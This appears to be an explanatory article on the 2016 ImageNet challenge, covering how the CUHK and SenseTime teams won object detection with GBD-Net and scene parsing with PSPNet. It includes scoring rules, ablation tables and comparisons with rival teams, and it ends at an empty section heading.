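# The CUHK and SenseTime wins at ImageNet 2016 and the rise of Chinese computer vision labs

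## The 2016 ImageNet challenge and who won it

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly contest in computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images. It ran from 2010 to 2017 and used photographs from ImageNet, a large hand-labelled collection. Each year the organisers released labelled training images, then ranked teams by how well their systems did on a separate test set whose labels they kept secret. Russakovsky and Deng, two of the organisers, called it "the standard benchmark for large-scale object recognition" in the contest's 2015 journal paper.

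In September 2016, joint teams from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and SenseTime, a young Hong Kong company specialising in image recognition, won two of the main events in the ImageNet challenge, object detection and scene parsing. Other Chinese groups (here, teams at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, whatever their members' nationality) took most of the remaining first places. The significance of these results depends on what the contest measured and which teams entered.

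Convolutional networks dominated the field by then. A convolutional network slides small grids of adjustable numbers, called filters, across an image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Later layers repeat this on the output of earlier ones, so that responses to edges combine into responses to textures and then to whole objects. To train the network, researchers repeatedly run labelled images through it and adjust the numbers to reduce its errors.

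### Five tasks, two kinds of training data

The 2016 challenge had five tasks (ImageNet, 2016). In object localization, a system had to name an object in a photograph, out of 1,000 possible categories, and draw a box round it. The organisers also ranked teams on the naming alone, which they called classification. Object detection meant finding and boxing every object from a list of 200 categories. Object detection from video meant doing the same in each frame for 30 of those categories, and the organisers separately ranked systems that also tracked each object between frames. Scene classification meant choosing the right kind of place out of 365. Scene parsing, new that year, meant giving every pixel one of 150 labels, such as sky, road, person or bed. Groups at MIT ran both scene tasks.

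The training data consisted of 1.2 million images for localization, 8 million for scene classification, and only 20,000 for scene parsing, where every region had to be outlined by hand.

Entries were also divided into two tracks. In the "provided data" track, teams could use only the images and annotations that the organisers had released for that year's tasks. Entries that used anything else, including new labels on existing images, went into the "external data" track. CUImage, the CUHK and SenseTime detection team, had an entry in the external track because it had marked 862 kinds of landmark on objects in the official training images. The extra labels did not raise its score. In ImageNet's results, CUImage scored 66.0% with external data and 66.3% with provided data. Only four teams entered detection with external data, while 21 entered with provided data, so the provided track is the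 better one for comparing laboratories.

### How the organisers kept score

Contests that ask systems to draw boxes round objects usually judge each box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box round a dog is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and a system draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) explained in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* that a box in the detection task was correct if its IoU was above 0.5. A shift of 40 pixels would lower the IoU to 0.43, and the box would count as wrong.

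The detection measure uses the confidence score attached to each box. For each category, the organisers went through a system's boxes from most to least confident, calculating precision (the share of boxes so far that were correct) and recall (the share of the real objects that those boxes had found) at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, if a test set has two dogs and a system's three dog boxes are right, wrong and right in order of confidence, precision is 1 when the system has found half the dogs and two thirds when it has found both, so average precision is about 0.83. A second box on the same dog would count as an error. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average over all categories.

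Under the rules, the team with the best accuracy in the most categories won the detection contest, regardless of its mean average precision (mAP).

The challenge scored both object and scene classification by top-5 error. A system gave five labels for each image, and the image counted as an error only if none of them matched the official label. This allowance is reasonable because a photograph might show both a dog and a sofa when the official label names only one. Localization was harder because at least one of the five guesses had to combine the right label with a box that overlapped the true one by more than half.

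The scene parsing score was the average of pixel accuracy and mean IoU. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. Mean IoU is the overlap measure calculated for each category's regions, then averaged over the 150 categories. If an image is 90% sky and 10% bird, and a system labels all of it sky, pixel accuracy is 0.90. The IoU is 0.90 for sky and zero for bird, so the mean is 0.45 and the combined score is 0.675. Mean IoU is included to lower the scores of systems that do well on large, common regions but ignore small or rare things.

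### The winners

The organisers announced the results on 26 September 2016. The table shows the provided-data rankings and, for each scene task, the single ranking that ImageNet published.

| Task | Winner | Institution | Winning score | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | CUImage | CUHK and SenseTime | 66.3% mAP, best in 109 of 200 categories | Hikvision, 65.3% |
| Object localization | Trimps-Soushen | Third Research Institute, Ministry of Public Security | 7.7% error | Hikvision, 8.7% |
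| Object classification | Trimps-Soushen | Third Research Institute, Ministry of Public Security | 2.99% top-5 error | ResNeXt, 3.03% |
| Detection from video | NUIST | Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology | 80.8% mAP | CUVideo, 76.8% |
| Detection from video with tracking | CUVideo | CUHK and SenseTime | 55.9% mAP | NUIST, 54.9% |
| Scene classification | Hikvision | Hikvision Research Institute | 9.0% top-5 error | MW, 10.2% |
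| Scene parsing | SenseCUSceneParsing | CUHK and SenseTime | 0.572 | Adelaide, 0.567 |

Hikvision is a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, and the Ministry of Public Security oversees China's police. ImageNet listed CUImage and NUIST without affiliations, but other documents supply them. *Crafting GBD-Net for Object Detection* (Zeng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2016), the winning team's own account, places its members in CUHK's Department of Electronic Engineering and at SenseTime. Qingshan Liu of the NUIST team was also on a scene parsing team that listed the university in Nanjing as its affiliation.

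In object detection, CUImage led Hikvision by one point of mAP, and the best single networks of the two teams both scored 63.4%. The gap looks much larger when counted by category, because a team wins a category however small its lead. CUImage won 109 categories, and Hikvision's three entries won 50 between them. Classification was closer. Trimps-Soushen beat ResNeXt by about 40 of the 100,000 test images, and CU-DeepLink, a fourth CUHK and SenseTime team, finished about 11 images further back. Hikvision's lead in scene classification was larger, at more than one percentage point.

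Teams also competed with ensembles, sets of separately trained networks whose outputs are combined. Combining networks usually raises accuracy, which favours teams with plenty of processors. Hikvision trained more than 20 networks for scene classification in two months on a newly built cluster, and CU-DeepLink trained more than 20 for object classification. Three independent participants calling themselves Future Vision had only a computer with a Core i3 processor and 4 GB of memory. They discarded 90% of the training images and ran out of time before producing a result.

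### The change since 2015

At the previous challenge, in 2015, the detection task was won by MSRA, a team from Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing. MSRA scored 62.1% and was best in 194 of the 200 categories. Qualcomm, the American chip company, came second with 53.6%, and CUImage third with 52.7%. MSRA also had the lowest errors on provided data in localization (9.0%) and classification (3.57%).

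ImageNet (2015) announced those results on 10 December 2015, so CUImage gained 13.6 points in a little over nine months. The organisers replaced some of the detection test images in between, so comparisons across the two years are approximate. Of the 21 teams in the 2016 provided-data track, only CUImage and Hikvision scored above MSRA's ensemble of the year before. Much of the field was catching up with ResNet, a method Microsoft had already published. ResNet is a very deep image network with shortcut connections between its layers, and most of the 2016 entries used it as a base.

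### How far the results show Chinese leadership

On its face, the record is very one-sided. ImageNet published 12 rankings in 2016, counting both data tracks, and a Chinese group came first in every one. Five of the seven runners-up in the table were also Chinese groups, including MW, a pair of researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University. In detection on provided data, the top five teams by mAP were all Chinese groups, although one shared a member with the National University of Singapore. It is hard to attribute such broad success to one exceptional laboratory or a lucky entry.

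The rankings cover only the teams that entered. The 2016 list contains no team from Google or Microsoft, and Qualcomm did not return. The American entries came mostly from universities and Samsung's American research arm, and of these only ResNeXt finished in the top five of any ranking.

The exception was ResNeXt, a team made up of Saining Xie, of the University of California, San Diego, and three researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory, including Kaiming He, the first author of the ResNet paper. It competed only in classification. ImageNet's localization list includes its entries, but they have no boxes, so their error there is meaningless. *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Girshick and colleagues, 2016) describes a deliberately simple design, a network that repeats one block with many parallel branches of the same shape. With this design the team finished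 second, 40 photographs in 100,000 behind the winner, which is little evidence that American laboratories had fallen behind in classification.

Google had focused on a different contest, COCO (Common Objects in Context), a rival detection challenge with its own images. The organisers of the two contests shared a workshop, and ImageNet (2016) lists talks there on 9 October by CUImage, Google and MSRA, whose talk was on segmentation, the outlining of individual objects. *G-RMI Object Detection* (Korattikara, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) presented Google's COCO detection entry, which won. It scored 41.3%, according to *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016), against 35.9% for Trimps-Soushen and 37.1% for MSRA's 2015 system. COCO scores are lower than ILSVRC scores partly because COCO averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to a very strict 0.95.

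These results don't show whether Google or CUImage had the better detector in the autumn of 2016. Trimps-Soushen entered both contests, which allows a rough comparison. It finished 4.5 points behind CUImage at ILSVRC and 5.4 points behind Google at COCO, where scores are lower and the same gap therefore means more. If anything, this favours Google, but the evidence is weak. It rests on one shared team, the contests used different images and scoring rules, and Trimps-Soushen may not have put equal work into both entries.

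The table supports the fairly strong claim that several separate Chinese groups could by then build systems at or near the best public standard in every task. It does not support the claim that China led the world in computer vision, because two of the laboratories best placed to dispute that claim did not enter, and one of them won the comparable contest held alongside.

### The end of the contest

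ILSVRC lasted one more year. Park and colleagues report that entries fell from a peak of 172 in 2016 to 115 in 2017, and that the best classification error dropped from 28% in 2010 to 2.3%. ImageNet (2017) announced that the workshop on 26 July would mark the last of the competitions and would focus on "unanswered questions and directions for the future". That day, it handed the three remaining tasks to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. With so few classification errors left, another year of rankings would probably have taught researchers little. In 2021, the notice for the ImageNet workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, described current models as close to "solving" the benchmark.

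CUImage's detection score was the contest's best for less than ten months. In July 2017, a joint team from the university in Nanjing and Imperial College London beat it with 73.2%.

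## How CUImage won object detection

CUImage assembled most of its detector from published methods and added one component of its own, the gated bi-directional network (GBD-Net), which combines a close view of each candidate object with wider views of its surroundings. Zeng and colleagues also measured how much accuracy most of the parts added, and these measurements help assess whether GBD-Net was responsible for the win.

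### From image to labelled boxes

The system followed the design of Girshick's *Fast R-CNN* (2015), which finds objects in four steps. The first step proposes a few hundred candidate boxes that might contain an object of any kind. The later steps cannot recover an object that every candidate misses, so researchers judge the first step by recall, the share of real objects that the candidates cover at an IoU above 0.5.

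CUImage proposed its boxes with an improved version of CRAFT, which Yang, Yan and colleagues introduced in *CRAFT Objects from Images* (2016). They started with a region proposal network, a small network that slides across the image and scores boxes of preset sizes and shapes. They found that it tended to pick out anything object-like, including background, and to miss objects of extreme size or shape, so they passed its boxes to a second network trained only to tell objects from background. With 300 boxes per image, adding the second network raised recall on ImageNet from 89.9% to 92.4%. Selective Search, an older method that groups similar neighbouring patches of an image, needed about 2,000 boxes to reach 92.1%.

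For the 2016 contest the team raised recall to 95.3%, again with 300 boxes. It trained on random crops so that large and small objects appeared about equally often, and it searched each test image at several sizes to catch small objects. It also balanced the training examples by having half of its processors train only on objects and the other half only on background. It added boxes from *LocNet* (Gidaris and Komodakis, 2015), a method that locates an object's edges by estimating probabilities for every row and column of a search region.

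The second step is to run the whole image through the convolutional layers once. This produces a feature map, a grid of the filters' responses. R-CNN, the predecessor of Fast R-CNN, ran the network separately on every candidate box and took 47 seconds per image. Fast R-CNN shared one map among all the boxes and took 0.3 seconds, not counting the time to propose the boxes.

CUImage's best feature maps came from ResNet-269, which the team made by adding more blocks of layers to Microsoft's 152-layer ResNet. The team trained it with stochastic depth, which Huang, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016). This technique skips a random selection of blocks at each training step but uses all of them at test time. In one 54-block network, an average of about 40 blocks were active at each step, which cut training time by roughly a quarter. It is unclear how much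 accuracy CUImage gained from stochastic depth. In the original ImageNet classification experiments, it gave a slightly higher error than ordinary training (21.98% against 21.78%). CUImage tested it on a 101-layer ResNet only in combination with a revised shortcut design, and the two together added 1.1 points of mAP.

The third step, region-of-interest pooling, turns boxes of different sizes into the fixed-size input that the later layers need. It divides the part of the feature map inside each box into a fixed number of cells and keeps the highest value in each cell. A large bus and a small bird therefore produce grids of the same dimensions.

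In the fourth step, the remaining layers use each grid to compute probabilities for the 200 categories and for "background", along with four numbers per category that shift and resize the box to fit the object better. The network learns both tasks together because the training error is the sum of a penalty for the wrong label and a penalty for a badly placed box. The system then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box for a category and discards others whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold.

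### How GBD-Net uses the surroundings of a box

A network sometimes can't classify a box from its contents alone. Zeng and colleagues use the example of a box around a rabbit's head. If the rest of the rabbit is hidden, the box is a correct detection, since the true box covers little more than the head. If the whole rabbit is visible, the same box covers too little of it and counts as an error. The contents of the box can look identical in both cases, so the network also needs information from outside it. But pooling a larger region into the same grid loses detail, such as the shape of the ears that distinguishes a rabbit from a hamster.

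GBD-Net therefore pools each candidate at four sizes with the same centre. It multiplies the width and height of the box by 1 + *p*, where the padding *p* is −0.2, 0.2, 0.8 or 1.7, so a side of 100 pixels becomes 80, 120, 180 or 270. The smaller network the team used for many of its experiments pools each region into a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so in this example a cell is about 6 pixels wide in the smallest region and 19 in the largest.

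The network next passes information, which the paper calls messages, between regions of neighbouring sizes, in one chain from the smallest region to the largest and in another chain back. For example, rabbit ears in a small region are evidence that a larger region contains a rabbit's head, and the head makes it more likely that the shapes in the small region are ears. Such evidence can mislead, as in the paper's picture of a girl wearing artificial rabbit ears. The network therefore multiplies each message by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that it calculates for each image. The filters that calculate the gate cover 3 × 3 cells, so a human face near the ears can lower the gate and weaken the message.

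The contest entry used version 2 of GBD-Net. For region *i*, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 4 (largest), its equations are:

$$h_i^1 = \sigma(h_i^0 \otimes w_i^1 + b_i^{0,1}) + G_i^1 \bullet \sigma(h_{i-1}^1 \otimes w_{i-1,i}^1 + b_i^1) \qquad (9)$$

$$h_i^2 = \sigma(h_i^0 \otimes w_i^2 + b_i^{0,2}) + G_i^2 \bullet \sigma(h_{i+1}^2 \otimes w_{i,i+1}^2 + b_i^2) \qquad (10)$$

$$h_i^{3,m} = \max(h_i^1, h_i^2) \qquad (11)$$

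$$h_i^3 = h_i^0 + \beta h_i^{3,m} \qquad (12)$$

The raised numbers are labels, not powers. The pooled features of the region are $h_i^0$. Equation 9 adds a message from the next smaller region to give $h_i^1$, and equation 10 adds one from the next larger region to give $h_i^2$. The smallest region has no smaller neighbour and the largest has no larger one, so those two messages are zero. Equation 11 takes the higher of $h_i^1$ and $h_i^2$ at each position to give $h_i^{3,m}$. Equation 12 scales this down and adds it to the original features to give the output $h_i^3$.

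The letters $w$ and $b$ stand for filters and constants that the network learns, and ⊗ stands for convolution. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and • multiplies two grids value by value. $G_i^1$ and $G_i^2$ are the gates. To calculate a gate, the network applies a filter to the original features of the region that sends the message, then converts each result $x$ to $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which lies between 0 and 1. The scale β is a constant that the team chose by experiment.

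In a made-up example for a single value in one grid, the input is 1.0 and the region's own term (the first part of equations 9 and 10) is 0.8 in both directions. A message of 2.0 arrives from the smaller region through a gate of 0.25, and the gate in the other direction is closed. Equation 9 gives 0.8 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.3, and equation 10 gives 0.8. The output uses the higher value, so with β at 0.1 it is 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 1.13. With both gates closed, it would be 1.08.

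The team kept these changes small because the layers after GBD-Net were already trained on unmodified features, and large changes to their input make them hard to retrain. Version 1 had no step that added the original features back, and it trained well only from carefully chosen starting values. It improved the smaller network by 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 for version 2. Results also depended on β. mAP was 53.6% with β at 0.1, 52.0% with β at 1 and 49.4% without GBD-Net.

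### Did the messages and gates help?

The team ran its experiments on val2, a part of the official validation images that it had kept out of training. It tested the region sizes and gates with version 1 on BN-net, a much shallower network than ResNet-269. A single region size gave an mAP of at most 46.3%, and the largest size alone gave 45.2%. The two smallest sizes together gave 47.4%, three sizes 48.0% and all four 48.9%, so a wide view helped when added to the close view but could not replace it.

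These figures alone do not show that the messages helped, since any network might do better with four views than with one. A comparison with an older method is more informative. *Object detection via a multi-region & semantic segmentation-aware CNN model* (Gidaris and Komodakis, 2015) describes each box through ten regions, including its halves, its borders and its surroundings, and simply joins their features. On BN-net this approach reached 47.3%, 1.6 points below GBD-Net. The two methods also used different regions, so the messages may not account for the whole difference. Averaging their scores gave 51.2%, which suggests that they picked up partly different information, though averaging usually helps.

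When trained from random starting values, the network without gates reached only 42.3% mAP, well below the 46.3% of the network with no messages. But when the team started the ungated network from the values of a trained GBD-Net, it reached 48.2%, just 0.7 points below the gated version. Most of the gates' benefit therefore came from making the network trainable, and Zeng and colleagues describe the gates that way in a later manuscript. Blocking misleading messages, as in the rabbit-ear example, probably contributed much less.

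GBD-Net also improved BN-net on other datasets, from 73.1% to 77.2% on PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark, and from 24.4% to 27.0% on COCO. But it helped stronger networks less. On ImageNet, version 2 added 3.7 points to BN-net, 2.5 to ResNet-152 and 2.2 to ResNet-269. It also increased processing time by up to 40%.

### The build-up from 56.6% to 68%

The table shows how the score on val2 rose as the team added parts to ResNet-269.

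| Addition | Gain credited in the paper | Running total (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-269 with published CRAFT boxes | – | 56.6% |
| GBD-Net | 2.2 | 58.8% |
| Improved CRAFT boxes | 1.9 | 60.7% |
| Testing at several image sizes | 1.3 | 62.0% |
| Left-right flip | 0.7 | 62.7% |
| Box voting | 1.3 | 63.3% |
| Looser threshold for removing duplicates | 0.4 | 63.7% |
| Whole-image context | 1.3 | 65.0% |
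| Ensemble of six models | 3.0 | 68.0% |

The paper lists a gain of 1.3 points for box voting, but the running total rises by only 0.6. The total is probably more reliable, because the later gains add up correctly from it. The gains also depend on the order in which the team added the parts, so they only roughly measure each part's contribution.

On these figures, GBD-Net supplied about a fifth of the 11.4-point rise. Four changes at test time, none of which needed a new network, supplied more, adding 3.0 points together. The system analysed copies of each image whose shorter side ranged from 400 to 800 pixels, and it averaged its results with those for a mirror image. It also loosened the threshold for discarding overlapping boxes from an IoU of 0.3 to 0.4. The fourth change, box voting, also came from Gidaris and Komodakis. It replaces the position of the most confident box with the confidence-weighted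 average position of all the boxes that overlap it by more than half. If two such boxes have left edges at 100 and 110 pixels and confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the new edge is at 104.

For whole-image context, a separate network estimated which of the 200 kinds of object appeared anywhere in the picture. The system combined those estimates with each box's score.

The team chose six models for its ensemble from ten candidates. Four were ResNet-269 models with GBD-Net that differed in their pretraining or starting values. The other two, a network from the CUHK and SenseTime classification team, CU-DeepLink, and a ResNet-101, did not use GBD-Net. Without the context scores, the best single model reached 63.5% and the first four together reached 66.0%. The CU-DeepLink network added another 0.8 points, more than the third or fourth ResNet-269 had, probably because its different design led to different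 mistakes.

The team picked this combination by its score on val2, so the 68% might be too high. But on the contest's secret test images, the ensemble beat the team's single GBD-Net by 2.9 points, almost the same as its 3.0-point lead on val2.

Even the full system made many errors. About two thirds of its confident false detections were on background or on objects that the annotators had not labelled. Another 24% gave an object the wrong category, and only 10% were badly placed boxes.

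### Why CUImage finished ahead of Hikvision

The two teams' best single models effectively tied on the test set, with 63.36% for CUImage's GBD-Net and 63.40% for Hikvision's. CUImage pulled ahead because combining models added 2.9 points to its score and only 1.9 to Hikvision's.

This makes it hard to credit the win to GBD-Net. The summary of Hikvision's method that ImageNet published includes nothing like GBD-Net, and Hikvision's detector appears to have used a ResNet of only 101 layers. In other respects the two systems were very similar. Hikvision also refined its candidate boxes in two stages, balanced its object and background examples, tested at several image sizes, flipped images and used box voting. It reported that its own form of whole-image context added more than three points.

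Without GBD-Net, CUImage's single model would probably have fallen behind Hikvision's, and the team would have lost its lead if its ensemble had scored about two points lower. But the same argument applies to the improved candidate boxes, which added nearly as much. CUImage most likely won because it made many small improvements and then combined its models particularly well.

The landmark labels in CUImage's external-data entry did not help either. The team used them to train a network that predicted the position and visibility of each landmark on an object, then combined features from around the landmarks with the usual score for the box.

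Other teams' results show how much depended on careful engineering. Many 2016 entries scored below the previous year's winner even though their networks were as good or better, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to implementation details. In 2015, MSRA's single model had reached 58.8% with Faster R-CNN, a version of Fast R-CNN that proposes its own boxes. In 2016, the team OutOfMemory combined Faster R-CNN with a 152-layer ResNet and scored 39.3%, while another team scored 59.1% with a 200-layer ResNet.

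Before training BN-net for detection, the CUImage team pretrained it to classify ImageNet photographs. Pretraining on cropped objects instead of whole photographs lowered the later detection score from 49.1% to 48.4%. The team traced the drop to a difference in resizing. Pretraining resized the image crops themselves, whereas Fast R-CNN resizes regions of the feature map. When the team added region-of-interest pooling to pretraining, the score rose to 49.9%.

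Most of the main parts were available to any laboratory. Fast R-CNN and ResNet came from Microsoft, stochastic depth from Cornell University, and LocNet and box voting from the École des Ponts ParisTech in France. Girshick had released his code under an open licence, and CUImage trained its models with a public multi-GPU version of Caffe, an open-source deep learning framework. CRAFT came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University. Two of its inventors, Bin Yang and Junjie Yan, were at SenseTime by the time they co-wrote the GBD-Net paper, and Yang and colleagues' project page lists CRAFT as a component of CUImage's 2015 entry. The CUHK and SenseTime researchers developed GBD-Net themselves, partly with SenseTime funding, and also published their code.

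Many later detectors predict labels and boxes directly, without a separate proposal step. *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026) attributes Fast R-CNN's slowness to that step. One 2016 entry, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, already predicted labels and boxes directly and processed about 60 images a second, but it scored only 41.3%.

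## How PSPNet won scene parsing

SenseCUSceneParsing, the joint CUHK and SenseTime team, won scene parsing with the Pyramid Scene Parsing Network (PSPNet). Two of the team's six members, Xiaogang Wang and Tong Xiao, were also on the detection team. PSPNet adds information from the whole image when labelling each pixel, much as the detection team's GBD-Net added information from the area around each candidate box.

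### Why a network can take a boat for a car

In 2016 most scene parsing systems were fully convolutional networks (FCNs), which output a label for every position in an image instead of one label for the whole. In *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) examined the mistakes an FCN made on the contest's images. It labelled a boat on a river as a car because the two looked alike, even though the water was strong evidence for a boat. In other pictures it labelled one part of a tower "skyscraper" and another part "building", and missed a pillow that had the same colour and texture as the sheet beneath it.

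Each value in an FCN's last layer depends on an area of the image called the receptive field. In a ResNet, this area is theoretically larger than the whole image, but earlier experiments had found that the part with a real influence on the value is much smaller. A river bank on the far side of the picture may therefore have almost no effect on the label of the boat.

### The ADE20K images

The contest used ADE20K, the dataset that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016). It has 20,210 training images, 2,000 validation images and about 3,000 test images. The organisers kept the 150 categories that cover the most pixels. Of these, 115 are objects, such as cars and tables, and 35 are "stuff", which has no fixed shape, such as sky and road. Stuff fills 61% of all pixels, while the objects fill 32%.

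One expert, Adela Barriuso, spent several years outlining and naming everything in the pictures. When she annotated 61 of them again after six months, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The differences came in roughly equal parts from the outlines, the names (a large car might become a truck) and objects she had marked in only one of the two rounds. Two outside annotators disagreed with her on 58.5% and 75% of pixels, mostly because they labelled far fewer objects. Using a single annotator made the data more consistent, but the scores partly measure how well a system learned her habits.

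The organisers treated 82.4% as an approximate human limit for pixel accuracy. The winning system reached 74.7% on the test images.

### From image to labelled pixels

PSPNet starts with a ResNet already trained to classify photographs. An ordinary ResNet halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, so an image 480 pixels wide ends up as a map 15 positions wide. A map that small is enough for identifying the main object but too coarse for outlining a streetlight. PSPNet's final map is one eighth of the image's width, or 60 positions here.

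To get the larger map, engineers remove the last two halvings. The later filters then cover a smaller part of the image than they did when the network learned them. Dilated convolution corrects this by leaving gaps between the positions a filter reads. At a dilation rate of 2, a 3 × 3 filter reads every second position and spans a 5 × 5 area, and at a rate of 4 it spans 9 × 9. The filter still has nine numbers per channel, so the network can keep the values it learned. *Wider or Deeper* (Wu, Shen and van den Hengel, 2016) describes this conversion, with rates of 2 and 4, for the network behind the University of Adelaide's second-placed entry.

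The map in this example has 60 × 60 positions and 2,048 channels, so each position holds 2,048 numbers. PSPNet's own component, the pyramid pooling module, then summarises the map at four levels of detail. It divides the map into grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 cells and averages each channel within each cell. The single cell of the 1 × 1 grid covers all 3,600 positions, while each cell of the 6 × 6 grid covers 10 × 10 positions, or 80 × 80 pixels of the original image.

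A further layer mixes the channels within each cell and reduces them from 2,048 to 512. Each of the four levels keeps a quarter of the channels so that together they have as many as the original map. The network then enlarges each grid to 60 × 60 by bilinear interpolation, which fills the new positions by blending the values of neighbouring cells. The 1 × 1 level becomes a map with the same 512 numbers at every position.

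Finally, the network joins the four enlarged maps to the original one, which gives 2,048 + 4 × 512 = 4,096 channels. Convolution turns these into a score for each of the 150 categories at each position, and the system enlarges the result to the size of the image. At the boat's position, half the channels describe the boat and its near surroundings, and the other half describe larger regions that include the river. During training, the network learns how much evidence of water should raise the score for "boat" and lower the score for "car".

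Very deep networks are hard to train, so the team also attached a second classifier partway through the ResNet. This classifier predicts the same pixel labels from less processed features. Training minimises a combined error,

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the error of the final prediction and $L_{\text{auxiliary}}$ that of the extra classifier. Both errors adjust all the layers before the point where they arise, so the earlier layers receive a correction by a shorter route. The team discarded the extra classifier after training.

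### How much each part added

Zhao and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured the results on the validation images.

| System | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50-layer ResNet with dilated convolution | 34.28% | 76.35% |
| + varied training images | 35.82% | 77.07% |
| + auxiliary loss | 37.23% | 78.01% |
| + pyramid pooling | 41.68% | 80.04% |
| 269 layers instead of 50 | 43.81% | 80.88% |
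| + testing at several image sizes | 44.94% | 81.69% |

Pyramid pooling accounted for 4.45 of the 10.66 points gained in mean IoU, more than any other change. The team also randomly flipped, resized, rotated and blurred the training images to vary them. The exact weight of the auxiliary loss made little difference, since every weight tested between 0.3 and 0.9 gave a mean IoU within 0.25 points of the best. Deepening the network from 50 layers to 101 added only 0.28 points, but going to 152 added another 0.66, and going to 269 another 1.19.

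Another experiment with the 50-layer network tested the parts of the pooling module separately and compared average pooling with max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each cell.

| Pooling | Mean IoU with max | Mean IoU with average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 grid only | 39.94% | 40.07% |
| All four grids | 40.18% | 41.07% |
| All four grids, fewer channels | 40.87% | 41.68% |

Without any pooling, the network scored 37.23%. Adding a single average over the whole image contributed 2.84 of the 4.45 points gained. Zhao and colleagues credit that idea to an earlier network, ParseNet. Their own additions, the finer grids and the channel reduction, contributed the other 1.61 points.

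The contest's organisers, Zhou and colleagues, later rebuilt PSPNet in different software, and their results support the case for pooling. Pooling raised the mean IoU of a 50-layer network from 35.5% to 42.0%, although an 18-layer network gained only 2.7 points.

The CUHK and SenseTime team also found that the way they computed batch normalisation mattered about as much. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs according to their average and spread over the images in a training batch. Scene parsing needs so much memory that each graphics processor might hold only two images, too few for a reliable estimate. PSPNet reached 41.3% when eight processors pooled their statistics over 16 images, but only 34.0% when each processor used its own two. Freezing the statistics at their pretrained values avoided most of this loss, giving 38.1%. The team had modified Caffe to share the statistics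 between processors, which may have been worth around three points over freezing them.

### The narrow lead over Adelaide

The contest drew 75 entries from 22 teams (Zhou, 2016, *Challenges for Deep Scene Understanding*). SenseCUSceneParsing led Adelaide by 0.24 points in pixel accuracy and 0.70 in mean IoU, and therefore by 0.47 in the combined score. The third-placed team, from the Chinese company Qihoo 360, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National University of Singapore, scored 55.57%, more than a point behind Adelaide. The table lists every entry from the top two teams, with ImageNet's scores as percentages.

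| Team | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SenseCUSceneParsing | Larger ensemble, training and validation images | 57.205% |
| SenseCUSceneParsing | "Dense" ensemble, training and validation images | 57.11% |
| SenseCUSceneParsing | Ensemble, training and validation images | 57.05% |
| SenseCUSceneParsing | Ensemble, training images only | 56.74% |
| Adelaide | Several models, several image sizes, CRF | 56.735% |
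| Adelaide | Several models, several image sizes | 56.615% |
| Adelaide | Single model, several image sizes | 56.41% |
| Adelaide | Several models, one image size | 56.17% |
| Adelaide | Single model, one image size | 55.39% |
| SenseCUSceneParsing | Best single model, training images only | 55.38% |

Adelaide's single model scored about one point higher than SenseCUSceneParsing's. The comparison is fair if SenseCUSceneParsing also tested its model at several image sizes. It probably did, because the validation scores in its contest summary are close to those in the last row of the table of PSPNet's parts.

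Wu and colleagues at Adelaide argued that most leading networks had become too deep to train properly, and their network used 38 wide layers instead of PSPNet's 269 narrower ones. It had no pyramid pooling or auxiliary loss, but it did use context through its last two layers, which had a dilation rate of 12 and together covered an area 392 pixels wide. At a single image size, it reached a mean IoU of 43.73% on the validation images, almost the same as the 269-layer PSPNet's 43.81%.

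SenseCUSceneParsing overtook Adelaide by combining models, as CUImage had done to pull ahead of Hikvision. With training images only, SenseCUSceneParsing's ensemble beat its best single model by 1.36 points. Adelaide gained just 0.2 points from combining models and another 0.12 from a conditional random field (CRF), a final step that adjusts labels to fit the edges and colours in the image. The winning team combined more varied models, using ResNets of 269 and 101 layers pretrained on ImageNet photographs and one of 152 layers pretrained on pictures of places. Adelaide had time to include only two pretrained networks.

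Training on the 2,000 labelled validation images also helped the team's three best entries, though other teams did the same. The team's ensemble trained without them finished 0.005 points ahead of Adelaide, effectively a tie. The extra images appear to account for 0.31 points of the 0.47-point lead over Adelaide, and the larger ensemble for the rest.

It is unclear whether Adelaide also trained on the validation images, because ImageNet's descriptions of the team's entries do not mention them. Adelaide later released a scene parsing model trained only on the training images, but it was not part of the contest ensemble. If Adelaide used only the training images, the two teams tied on equal data. If it used both sets, SenseCUSceneParsing matched it with fewer images and won by 0.47 points on equal data.

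Adelaide probably would not have won with extra images alone. A team from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore entered the same ensemble with and without validation images and got identical scores, and another team, NUS_FCRN, gained 0.18 points with them. The win is therefore good evidence that the CUHK and SenseTime team built the best ensemble, but much weaker evidence that PSPNet was the best network.

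Like PSPNet, the Qihoo 360 team's entry used the whole scene. It added features from a separate network that classified the type of place. Together, these features and training on enlarged images raised the score of the team's 152-layer model from 52.9% to 54.7%.

### Other datasets and later use

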